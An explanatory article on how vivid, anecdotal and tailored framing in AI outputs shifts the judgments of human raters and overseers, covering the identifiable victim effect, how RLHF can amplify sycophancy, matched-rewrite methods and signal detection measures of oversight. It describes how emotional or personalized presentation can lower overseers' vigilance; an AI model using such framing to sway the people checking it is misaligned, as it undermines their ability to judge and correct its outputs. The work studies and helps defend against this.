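# Vivid and personalized framing in AI outputs and its effect on human overseers' judgments

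## What is vivid personalized framing, and when does it distort a judgment?

Vivid personalized framing presents information through one person's story, striking detail, emotional language or remarks aimed at the particular reader, when a plain statement could make the same claim. Researchers have studied its effects on charitable giving, health behavior and persuasion for decades. More recently, it has become relevant to AI oversight because people now judge large amounts of text written by language models. An overseer is a person who rates AI answers, checks them for errors or decides whether to act on them. A rater is an overseer who scores or compares answers, often to produce training data. If changing an answer's style but not its content changes these people's judgments, those judgments are partly about style.

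Suppose a company makes an app that calculates insulin doses, and it asks an AI system whether to release an update. The system could answer like this:

> Do not release the update yet. A new rounding rule sometimes sets the dose too high. It would harm about 40 of 10,000 users.

Or it could answer like this:

> Do not release the update yet. Maria, one of the test users, tried it last Tuesday. She took the dose on her screen before dinner, and an hour later her terrified seven-year-old son found her unconscious on the kitchen floor. A new rounding rule sometimes sets the dose too high, which would harm about 40 of 10,000 users. You have a seven-year-old yourself.

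Both answers give the same advice, cause and figure. In Freling's (2014) terms, the figure is statistical evidence, a numerical summary of many instances, and Maria's story is anecdotal evidence, a description of one instance. But the longer answer changes four features of the text at once, so a manager who reacts to it could be reacting to any of them.

### Four features in one story

The Tuesday, the dinner and the kitchen floor are concrete details. A detail can be concrete without involving a person or a feeling, as in "the screen showed 12 units where the correct dose was 8". The word "terrified" adds emotional tone, which a writer could also add to the short answer with a single adverb ("would tragically harm"). Vividness is the degree to which a text is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging. It covers both concrete detail and emotional tone, which is one reason people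 confuse the two.

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite short arguments in four ways. Storytelling added a personal anecdote. Imagery added a mental picture, such as a sentence about watching ferrets dart around the room in an argument for keeping them as pets. Vivid language swapped in descriptive or sensory words. Loaded words changed the text least, adding feeling but no new detail, as when a shortened lifespan became a "heartbreakingly" shortened one. The rewriting raised the arguments' emotional appeal in 94% of cases, but in 74% human judges found a different emotion from the one the model was aiming for. So the emotional tone of a text does not determine what a reader will feel.

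An identified case, such as Maria, is one particular person, usually with a name or a picture, who stands for a problem that could also be described with a statistic. It is hard to identify somebody without adding detail, since even a name conveys information, and readers may feel more for women or mothers than for users in general. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this by identifying people without any personal detail. They gave students $10 each and then took the money back from half of them. Those who kept theirs could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Students who drew the number just before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it just after gave $2.12. There were only 76 students, and the experimenters assigned whole sessions of about ten to one version or the other, so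 the evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests. Still, the design shows that identification can be separated from vividness when studying the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help an identified person more than statistical victims.

The remark about the manager's child is an example of tailoring, which means adapting a message to the reader's traits, views or history. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of personalization. In style-based personalization, an AI adapts its manner of speaking to the user's personality, as when a chatbot becomes brisk with a brisk user. In context-based personalization, it adapts the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the user's circumstances and values, as in the remark about the seven-year-old.

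"Personalized" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that a message is about a particular person, as Maria's story is, or that it is addressed to one, as the closing remark is. Experiments on donations to victims mostly use stories about somebody else, while research on health messages, advertising and political persuasion studies messages tailored to the recipient. Findings about one kind are weak evidence about the other, since a story about a stranger can be identical for every reader and a tailored message can consist entirely of statistics.

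Even research on fitted messages has no settled vocabulary. In *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024) collected 28 different definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalization from the literature and from interviews with researchers. They propose using "tailoring" for rules that match content to general group characteristics, and "personalization" for inserting a user's own information, such as a name, or for inferences about the individual. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, which concerns an intervention for people with a rare disorder that makes sunlight dangerous to them, notes that many writers use the two words interchangeably. It also quotes an older definition under which tailoring must be based on an assessment of the individual. This matters when reading experiments,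 because either term could describe a standard text that opens with "Dear Anna" or an argument rebuilt around Anna's finances, which are very different treatments.

### What overseers do, and what their mistakes cost

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. It requires people to monitor what the system does and intervene when they see reason to. Rating answers for training data is a less direct kind of control, but it also depends on a person's judgment, which presentation could affect in the same way.

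A rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Nobody acts on the pick right away, so a wrong one does no immediate harm. But the pick goes into a dataset, and if many raters share a bias, the next model can learn it and repeat it in answers to people who never saw the original pair.

An overseer can miss a faulty output or reject a sound one. In Gaube and colleagues' example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the risks include missed findings, delayed diagnoses and unnecessary medical interventions. Discrimination is how well the overseer tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the response threshold is how much evidence of error the overseer needs before flagging an output. A frightening story might lower the threshold without changing discrimination. The overseer would then catch more errors but also reject more sound outputs, and counting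 only the caught errors would make the story look helpful.

Approving actions is the job with the most immediate stakes. Gaube and colleagues call it real-time oversight when a person can halt, modify or override a single output before harm occurs. If the product manager wrongly approves the insulin update, people get hurt, while wrongly refusing it would leave users with the problem it was meant to fix. The relevant measure is reliance, which is how often a person follows the AI's answer. Following a wrong answer is over-reliance. Unlike error-finding, approval may depend on more than facts. Two managers who agree that the risk is 40 in 10,000 can disagree about whether the benefits justify it.

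### How raters' choices train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the preferences are collected: a person sees a request and two candidate answers and chooses one. The reward model gives each answer a number, called its reward. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g is A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Fitting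 the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. When the language model is then adjusted to earn high rewards, there is usually a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The recorded choices don't include the raters' reasons, so a preference for a moving story and a preference for a correct dose enter the reward model in the same way.

Preference training is only one part of how developers now train models. Lambert places it beside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where a program decides whether the answer is right. Raters' taste for anecdotes has little effect on that kind of score. Lambert describes preference training as largely about the style of language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so presentation matters more there.

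Training can also amplify a bias in the data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A feature becomes more common if it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the model's answers before training. The theorem holds for any bounded measure of a feature, so it also applies to whether an answer contains an anecdote.

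Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model includes an anecdote in 20% of its answers, and that raters choose the answer with the anecdote 55% of the time when everything else is equal. That mild preference is worth about 0.2 points of reward. With β at 1, training raises the share of answers with an anecdote to about 23%. With β at 5, the share rises to about 41%, because training optimizes harder for the same preference. The shift also depends on how mixed the model's behavior is at the start. If the model never uses anecdotes, this process can't increase their share.

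### When a shift counts as distortion

Responding to vividness is not necessarily a mistake. A presentation effect is a change in judgment caused by how content is expressed, with the content held fixed. Holding content fixed is difficult because a vivid detail can also be evidence. Emotions can also fit the facts. Chen and colleagues point out that fear is justified when the house is burning. A shift in judgment is a distortion only if the added material should not change the answer to the question the overseer was asked. Tone is relevant when a rater judges which of two replies would better comfort a frightened patient, but it should not affect a judgment about which reply states the dose correctly.

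Suppose the manager reads the short answer, takes "harm" to mean a few shaky minutes, and is ready to approve the release. The long answer, with Maria's story, then changes the manager's mind. The story has not distorted the manager's judgment, even though this looks like a textbook case of being swayed by a sad story, because it adds the fact that an overdose can leave a user unconscious. The two answers give the same number but differ in content. A fair comparison would need a matched pair, two versions with the same content that differ in one feature of presentation, so the short answer would also have to mention loss of consciousness.

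Now suppose that it does. Suppose too that Maria is real, her case is typical, and she was one of the test users the company used to calculate the rate of 40 in 10,000. After reading about her, the manager thinks the risk must be higher than that. This is an error, because the rate already includes Maria and the manager has counted her twice. The reaction is still easy to defend, since everything in the story is true and relevant.

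The criterion is easy to apply when a question has a known answer. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), participants made 2,400 judgments about claims, half of them true and half false, without looking anything up. How often they accepted false claims varied with the framing (p = .038), and accepting a false claim is a mistake whatever the cause. For true claims, the variation was not statistically reliable (p = .23), but one significant test and one non-significant test do not show that framing affects the two kinds of claim differently. Among people who knew the topic well, both the original and the emotional wording led to false acceptance above chance, so the original wording was not a safe baseline.

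Many approval decisions have no known correct answer. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) makes this point about donations. Because no one can say what the correct gift is, no one can say that people give too much to an identified victim or too little to statistical ones, only that they are inconsistent. The same holds for a manager who would refuse the update after reading one version of a matched pair and approve it after reading the other. At least one of those decisions does not follow from the manager's own standards, but the inconsistency does not reveal which. The dry version may be the one that distorts the judgment, because a reader may give too little thought to forty injured people who appear only as a number.

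Tailoring makes this harder still, because a reader's circumstances often should affect the advice. A person near retirement has good reason to weigh risk differently from a 25-year-old. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people to rank three comparably viable stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. No ranking was correct, so moving toward the AI's ranking was not necessarily an error. But the researchers had assigned that ranking in advance, without regard to the participant, and the AI would have used the same personal profile to argue for a different one. The fit between the argument and the participant's profile was therefore not evidence that the recommendation suited them. The final rankings alone don't show whether a participant was misled by that fit or found a new and sound reason in the tailored argument.

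### How large is a large effect?

Researchers in this field report the size of a shift in three main ways, which a single result can illustrate. In their first study, Small and colleagues gave 121 people $5 each and a letter asking for donations to relieve a food crisis in Africa. People who read about one girl, with her picture, donated $2.12 on average, while those who read statistics donated $1.21.

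Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Here the difference is 91 cents and the standard deviation is about $1.91, so d is about 0.48. The correlation r measures the same link between the letter and the gift on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one; here it is about .23. Partial eta squared, which Small and colleagues report as .06, is the variation in giving associated with the type of letter, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the experiment leaves unexplained.

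The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed rough labels for these measures, and *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) lists them side by side. Cohen proposed the last row for eta squared, but researchers commonly apply it to partial eta squared.

| Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Correlation r | .1 | .3 | .5 |
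| Eta squared | .01 | .06 | .14 |

The rows do not convert exactly into one another (a d of 0.5 between two equal-sized groups is an r of about .24, not .3). *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the other group. With no effect, that chance is 50%. For bell-shaped scores it is about 56% at a d of 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8, so the two groups' scores overlap a great deal even when the effect is "large".

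Lakens also warns that the labels are arbitrary and that a study's design can change the effect size. In one example, the same one-point difference between two film ratings gives a partial eta squared of .26 if different people rate each film and .71 if the same people rate both. Published effects also tend to be too large. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median r of .36 among 900 effects from ordinary studies and .16 among 93 from preregistered ones, whose researchers had publicly registered their plans before collecting data. The two sets differed in other ways, including the share of clinical studies, so selective reporting may not explain the whole gap. Still, an r of .36 from an old, small experiment is probably too high.

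How much a small effect matters depends on how often it repeats. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* rates an r of .05 as very small for explaining a single event but possibly consequential before long. It considers an r of .40 or more probably a gross overestimate. An effect of .05 would hardly show in a manager's decision about one insulin update. But if a reward model learns from a great many comparisons that all slightly favor answers containing a story, the same effect could be enough to change how the next model writes.

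## How can the effect of presentation be separated from the effect of content?

A company that wants to know whether its raters reward warm language could start with the ratings it already has, but warm answers may score higher than neutral ones even if the raters don't care about warmth. Suppose 80% of the warm answers are accurate but only 40% of the neutral ones are, and raters give every accurate answer an 8 out of 10 and every inaccurate one a 4. Warm answers would then average 7.2 and neutral answers 5.6. This situation is plausible because a more capable model may be better at both facts and tone.

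The same problem can hide a real effect. If weak models make more errors but also write more warmly, the errors lower their ratings while the warmth raises them, and the two groups of answers could have the same average rating.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes how correlated features mislead people who study reward models. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, then comparing the average rewards of positive and negative reviews measures the effect of typos along with that of sentiment. A reward model that ignored sentiment could seem to respond strongly to it.

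### Building a matched pair

To make a matched pair, the experimenter changes one feature of an answer's presentation, then randomly assigns people to see either the original or the edited version. A difference in the average ratings then comes from that feature or from something else the edit changed.

The hard part is changing one feature of a text without changing anything else. Language models can edit text cheaply (Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice), but they often change more than they are instructed to. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was supposed to change.

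Reber and colleagues' method, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), deals with this by rewriting each answer twice. Here is how it could work for emotional tone, using a carelessly typed warning about the insulin app:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Dont release teh update. A new rounding rule sometimes sets the dose too high, it would harm about 40 of 10,000 users. |
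| Rewrite that adds emotion | Do not release the update. Alarmingly, a new rounding rule sometimes sets the dose too high. It would tragically harm about 40 of 10,000 users. |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, with the emotion removed | Do not release the update. A new rounding rule sometimes sets the dose too high. It would harm about 40 of 10,000 users. |

Comparing the original with the emotional version would mix the effect of tone with the effect of spelling, so the experimenter compares the two rewrites, which are equally tidy. If R is the score that a version receives, the effect of emotion on this answer is R(emotion added) − R(emotion added, then removed). When an original is already emotional, the rewriter removes the emotion first and then puts it back. The estimate is the average of these effects over many answers.

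Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they knew the right answer. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review shouldn't affect its reward, so the true effect of an opening vowel should be about zero. One misspelled review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite, an opening vowel appears to lower the reward by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both moved away from zero.

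The correction also matters for reward models that people use. On several leading ones, the simple comparison gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did and a smaller effect of sentiment.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same whether it is adding the feature or removing it, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Spelling corrections plausibly satisfy both. Vivid stories can easily violate the first, because a model adding Maria to the warning must invent the dinner and the kitchen floor, while a model removing her only deletes them. Only one of the two versions then contains the invented facts, so rewriting twice does not cancel them out. RATE removes the rewriter's consistent side effects from the comparison, but someone still has to check whether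 the two versions differ in content.

### What to check before using a pair

Both versions should make the same claims. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used RATE to build pairs for human raters and reward models, illustrates wordiness with two answers about exercise. The short answer lists benefits for the heart, muscles and stress. The wordy one also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so a rater may prefer it for the extra advice rather than the wordiness. Researchers can catch such differences by having two people who don't know the experiment's purpose list every factual claim in each version, then repairing or dropping any pair whose versions make different claims.

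Implied claims are harder to catch than stated ones. Readers might take "tragically" to mean that some users would die, but take "harm" alone to mean a few dizzy spells. The experimenter can check for this by asking a separate group of readers how serious they think the harm is. If their answers differ between versions, the safest fix is to state the severity explicitly in both.

An experiment needs to control for length because a longer answer can look more thorough. The relative difference is what matters, because 20 extra words are hard to notice in a 500-word answer but double a 20-word one. Padding the plain version to match the vivid one is risky, since the padding can add content. A third version, as long as the vivid one but with dull detail, would help. It might give the phone model, the app's version number and the time of the test, none of which bears on the decision. If this version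 shifts judgments as much as the vivid one does, vividness is probably not the cause.

Readers also have to notice the difference in vividness. The language models in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* often produced a different emotion from the one intended, so telling a rewriter to make a text vivid does not guarantee that readers will find it vivid. A separate group should rate how vivid each version is. If these raters see no difference, a finding that overseers judged both versions alike does not show whether vividness affects judgment. The overseers should not rate vividness before they judge, because doing so would draw their attention to style.

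### When the votes already exist

Often a developer has a large set of past comparisons and no chance to rerun them as an experiment. It can then add presentation to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ(β_i − β_j + γ·(x_i − x_j))

Here σ(t) is 1 / (1 + e^−t), β is quality, x describes the presentation, and γ is the weight that raters give to it. For example, x could be 1 for an answer with an anecdote and 0 for an answer without one. With several features, x and γ become lists with one number for each feature.

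Suppose system i's answers, all with anecdotes, beat system j's answers, all without, in 60% of votes. That is a lead of about 0.41 in log-odds. If we estimate from other votes that an anecdote adds 0.2, then presentation accounts for about half of the lead, and with equal presentation system i would win only about 55% of the time. The estimate has to come from other votes because, if system i always used anecdotes and system j never did, votes between the two could not show whether raters liked the system or the anecdotes.

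LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applies this model to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two AI models' answers, and finds that length has a much larger weight than headers, lists or bold type. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, so a gap of 20 words counts for more between short answers than between long ones.

The method's main weakness is that β is a single number for each system, its average quality, while the quality of a system's answers varies. If a model adds anecdotes mainly on questions it answers well, its answers with anecdotes are better than its average, and the regression attributes the difference to the anecdotes. LMSYS acknowledges this problem for length, since working through a reasoning question step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so a correction for length may also remove some of the effect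 of real quality. Adding more presentation features to x doesn't fix this, because the missing variable is the quality of the individual answer. Randomized experiments would fix it, and LMSYS says it hopes to run some.

### Why error-finding needs both hits and false alarms

Even with perfectly matched pairs, a count of caught errors cannot show whether vivid text changed how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs or only how readily the reviewer flags an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate the two effects. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone.

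In this theory, each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags the output if the suspicion passes a cut-off. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts overlap because some errors look plausible and some correct statements look odd. The standard version assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of equal width for wrong outputs.

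Suppose a reviewer reading plain text flags 80% of wrong outputs (the hit rate, H) and 20% of right ones (the false-alarm rate, F). In a bell curve, 20% of cases lie more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the reviewer's cut-off for flagging must be 0.84 standard deviations above the average for right outputs. Since 80% of wrong outputs exceed it, it must also be 0.84 below the average for wrong outputs. The two averages are therefore 1.68 standard deviations apart. This distance, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination and is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones.

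Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the general formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The measure c describes the response threshold as the distance between the cut-off and the midpoint of the two averages. For this reviewer, c is 0. It is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to flag and negative for those who flag readily.

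Now suppose that with vivid text the reviewer catches only 65% of the errors. The interpretation depends on the false alarms:

| Text | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Vivid, same false alarms | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Vivid, fewer false alarms | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |

If the reviewer still flags 20% of right outputs, the reviewer has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If that rate falls to 10%, this ability has barely changed, but the reviewer now needs more evidence before flagging anything. An experiment that used only wrong outputs couldn't distinguish these two cases, because the reviewer would flag 65% of the outputs in both.

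In the middle row, c rises to 0.23 even though the cut-off is still 0.84 above the average for right outputs. The wrong outputs now arouse less suspicion, which lowers the midpoint from which c is measured.

A reviewer who is shown one right and one wrong output side by side and asked which is wrong would pick correctly about 88% of the time with a d′ of 1.68, and about 81% of the time with a d′ of 1.23. This task involves no threshold, because the reviewer has to choose one of the two. The same is true when a rater must pick the better of two answers, so a threshold shift is a problem for error-finding and approval but not for pairwise ratings.

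Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor substitute for these measures. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer in the bottom row is right about 89% of the time, compared with 80% for plain text, despite missing 35% of the errors instead of 20%. Accuracy rises because most outputs are correct and the reviewer wrongly flags fewer of them. In 1,000 outputs, the shift means 7.5 more missed errors and 95 fewer false alarms. This is an improvement if a missed error does less than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. For insulin doses, it probably does more. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. It also recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors, because people can score well on a test that counts only hits by being suspicious of everything.

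### Threshold shifts in real experiments

One example is *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players to recognize misinformation by having them spread it. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as a sign that it worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a reanalysis of the data that separated discrimination from response bias. In all but two cases, players had become more skeptical of both true and false headlines without getting better at telling them apart.

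One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which discrimination improved with a d of 0.45. But everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The improvement disappeared (d = 0.04, p = .63). A sample of 150 could miss a very small effect, but an effect of 0.45 should have shown up. Experiments on vividness should therefore show the plain version of every output to some overseers and the vivid version to others, because otherwise the errors in the vivid outputs might be harder to spot for reasons unrelated to vividness.

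Presentation can also shift a threshold without affecting accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there; their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without help. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different. The experiment varied the interface rather than the vividness of a text, so it shows only that this kind of shift can happen unnoticed.

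Presentation can also change AI overseers' judgments. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. They kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed while varying the assistant's account of how it had checked them. When the evidence did not indicate which restaurant it was about, accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with a detailed one. Accuracy fell because the overseers wrongly rejected 60% of the good recommendations instead of 39%. They caught 99% of the errors with no account and 100% with a detailed one, but the errors were easy to find because the evidence against them was always on the screen. The d′ values, 2.42 and 2.66, are less informative than they look because, at such high hit rates, they depend on a handful of misses.

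Hit rates that high cause another problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and right outputs. A reviewer who catches 10 errors out of 10 then has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

The assumption of equally wide curves is harder to handle. Suppose suspicion varies 1.5 times as much among wrong outputs as among right ones, and a reviewer starts at 80% hits and 20% false alarms. If the reviewer only raises the cut-off until false alarms fall to 10%, d′ rises from 1.68 to 1.83, and the reviewer appears to have improved. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot test the assumption with yes-or-no decisions. If reviewers instead rate how sure they are that an output is wrong, say from 1 to 6, each step on the scale is a separate cut-off with its own hits and false alarms. Researchers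 can then estimate the widths of the curves, or use a measure of discrimination that doesn't assume they are equal.

These experiments also need many judgments. With 100 wrong and 100 right outputs per version, the drop in d′ from 1.68 to 1.23 has a standard error of about 0.28, so a study of that size would often fail to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a study needs roughly 300 wrong and 300 right outputs per version, or about 1,200 judgments in total. It needs more if judgments by the same reviewer resemble one another.

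### Identifying a person without describing one

Matching the claims is hardest for identified cases. Small and Loewenstein avoided the problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

In their laboratory experiment, students who had kept their $10 gave more when they drew the recipient's number just before deciding on a gift than when they drew it just after. No one learned who the other person was. The average gifts differed by $1.30 (d of about 0.60), mostly because students who drew first gave larger amounts, not because more of them gave. About 46% gave at least half of their money when the draw came first, compared with 19% when it came afterwards, while similar shares gave nothing (15% and 19%).

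The paper reports 76 students but also lists 76 gifts, even though only half of the students in a session had money to give. If the number of gifts is right, there were probably about 15 sessions of ten students. The significance test (p = .02) treats every gift as independent, although the researchers assigned whole sessions to one version or the other.

The field experiment did not have this problem, because it randomly assigned individuals to one of two versions of its letter. The researchers paid 234 people in public places in Pittsburgh $5 to fill out an unrelated survey. Each person then got a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes, asking for some of that money. The letter described four real families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen which of them would get the house, and in the other it would choose later. Neither version identified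 the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not (d of about 0.26). This time more people also gave something at all (69.5% against 56.9%). Both differences are only just significant (p = .05).

Even this small change in wording could carry information. Readers might think a charity that has already chosen a family is more likely to finish the house, or that the family must be especially needy. Small and Loewenstein therefore showed the letters to 42 other students and asked about both. The average answers differed by only 0.1 on a seven-point scale. This is a good check to copy, though 42 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The students who read that the family had been chosen also did not report significantly more sympathy, so the study does not show that emotion caused the larger gifts. Those students were not giving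 away any money, which may have weakened their reactions.

The design can be combined with other features, as in *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups*, which also identifies recipients only by an assigned number and varies whether they belong to the giver's own group.

An experiment on the insulin update could use the same idea. Both versions of the AI's answer would say that the company will interview one of the affected test users, but in one version the company has already picked the user, and in the other it will pick tomorrow. If managers were more cautious after reading that the user had been picked, added detail about the user could not be the reason. But this is a much weaker treatment than Maria's story, which also has a name, a frightened child and a kitchen floor, so her story could still affect managers' decisions even if this treatment did not.

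## Do people respond more to one identified person than to statistics?

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished individual lives from statistical lives in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths. A statistical life is one that a policy, such as making a road safer, would save without anyone knowing whose it was. Schelling thought people would send many small donations to a six-year-old girl who needed an expensive operation, but would hardly react to news that a tax shortfall was making hospitals slightly worse and causing a few more preventable deaths.

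This was an observation, not an experiment. Almost thirty years later, in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) set out four possible causes of the difference and ran the first tests of them. Adding vivid details about a victim did not make people think it more important to save that victim's life, but the share of the people at risk who would be saved did affect their judgments.

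Researchers have since used the term "identifiable victim effect" for several different comparisons. Some compare an identified person with an unidentified one, as Small and Loewenstein did when they varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen. Others compare one person with a group. Charities often care more about whether a person's story raises more money than a set of figures, but replacing the figures with a story changes the number of people, the vividness and the information all at once. The long answer about the insulin app differs from all of these because its reader gets both Maria's story and the figure of 40 in 10,000.

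### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested the effect of identifying victims separately from the effect of their number. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University to read about either one or eight sick children who would die without a new drug. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in total, whether it would save one child or eight. Students then stated how much they would give, without actually paying.

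The researchers also varied what students learned about the children. Some read only that the children were ill. Others also learned their age (two), their age and names, or their age and names along with a photograph. To keep the photographs comparable, the researchers cut a group portrait of the eight children into eight separate pictures and showed each child equally often. These were the average gifts, in shekels:

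| What students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Illness only | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.90 | 43.48 |

Identifying the children made almost no difference for the group of eight. But a single photographed child attracted nearly twice as much as a single unidentified child, and nearly twice as much as all eight photographed children together, even though the eight included that child.

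The pattern is less clear than the top and bottom rows suggest. Students who learned a single child's age offered an average of 26 shekels instead of 47, though the drop was not significant, and the version with a name did not differ significantly from any other. Each version had only about 31 students, and the standard deviation in one version was 123 shekels, so averages could easily differ this much by chance. The test of whether identification mattered more for one child than for eight gave p = .042.

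Kogut and Ritov then repeated the experiment with 112 students, using only the least and most detailed versions. Students offered an average of 52.9 shekels for one identified child and 36.1 for one unidentified child. They offered less for an identified group (29.9) than for an unidentified group (45.4), but that difference was not significant.

A final experiment used real money. The researchers paid 78 students ten shekels each, and the students could donate any of it or add more of their own. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one photographed child and 3.22 for eight, a large difference (d of about 0.70). But every child in this experiment was identified, so it leaves open whether identification was the reason for the difference.

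The preference for one identified person also seems to depend on seeing one case at a time. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), Kogut and Ritov report that one identified victim attracted larger real contributions than a group when people judged each separately, but that people favored the group when they had to choose between the two. If this carries over to AI outputs, raters who compare two answers side by side may react differently from reviewers who see one output at a time.

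### One girl, millions of people, or both

The best-known comparison of a person with statistics comes from Small and colleagues. In their third experiment, they again gave people $5 each and a letter asking for a donation. This time there were 159 people and three versions of the letter. One described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and showed her picture. Another gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The third described Rokia and also gave the figures.

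People gave $2.38 on average after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after reading the figures alone and $1.43 after reading both. The letter about Rokia alone raised significantly more than either of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons).

The two letters differed in more than whether they featured one person or statistics. Readers of the letter about Rokia learned that their money would go to her and would change her life for the better. The other letter gave figures on hunger in four countries but no idea of what a gift would achieve. Someone who gave more to Rokia might have been moved by her face, or might have concluded that the money would do more good.

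The combined letter is the most relevant to an overseer, because the long answer about the insulin app also adds a person's story to a figure. Adding Rokia's story to the figures raised the average gift by 29 cents, but with about 53 people per letter, the true increase could be anywhere from nothing to a dollar. So even the classic experiment, which found a large effect when the story replaced the statistic, gives little support to the idea that people react more strongly when a story accompanies a statistic.

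### Why might one person matter more?

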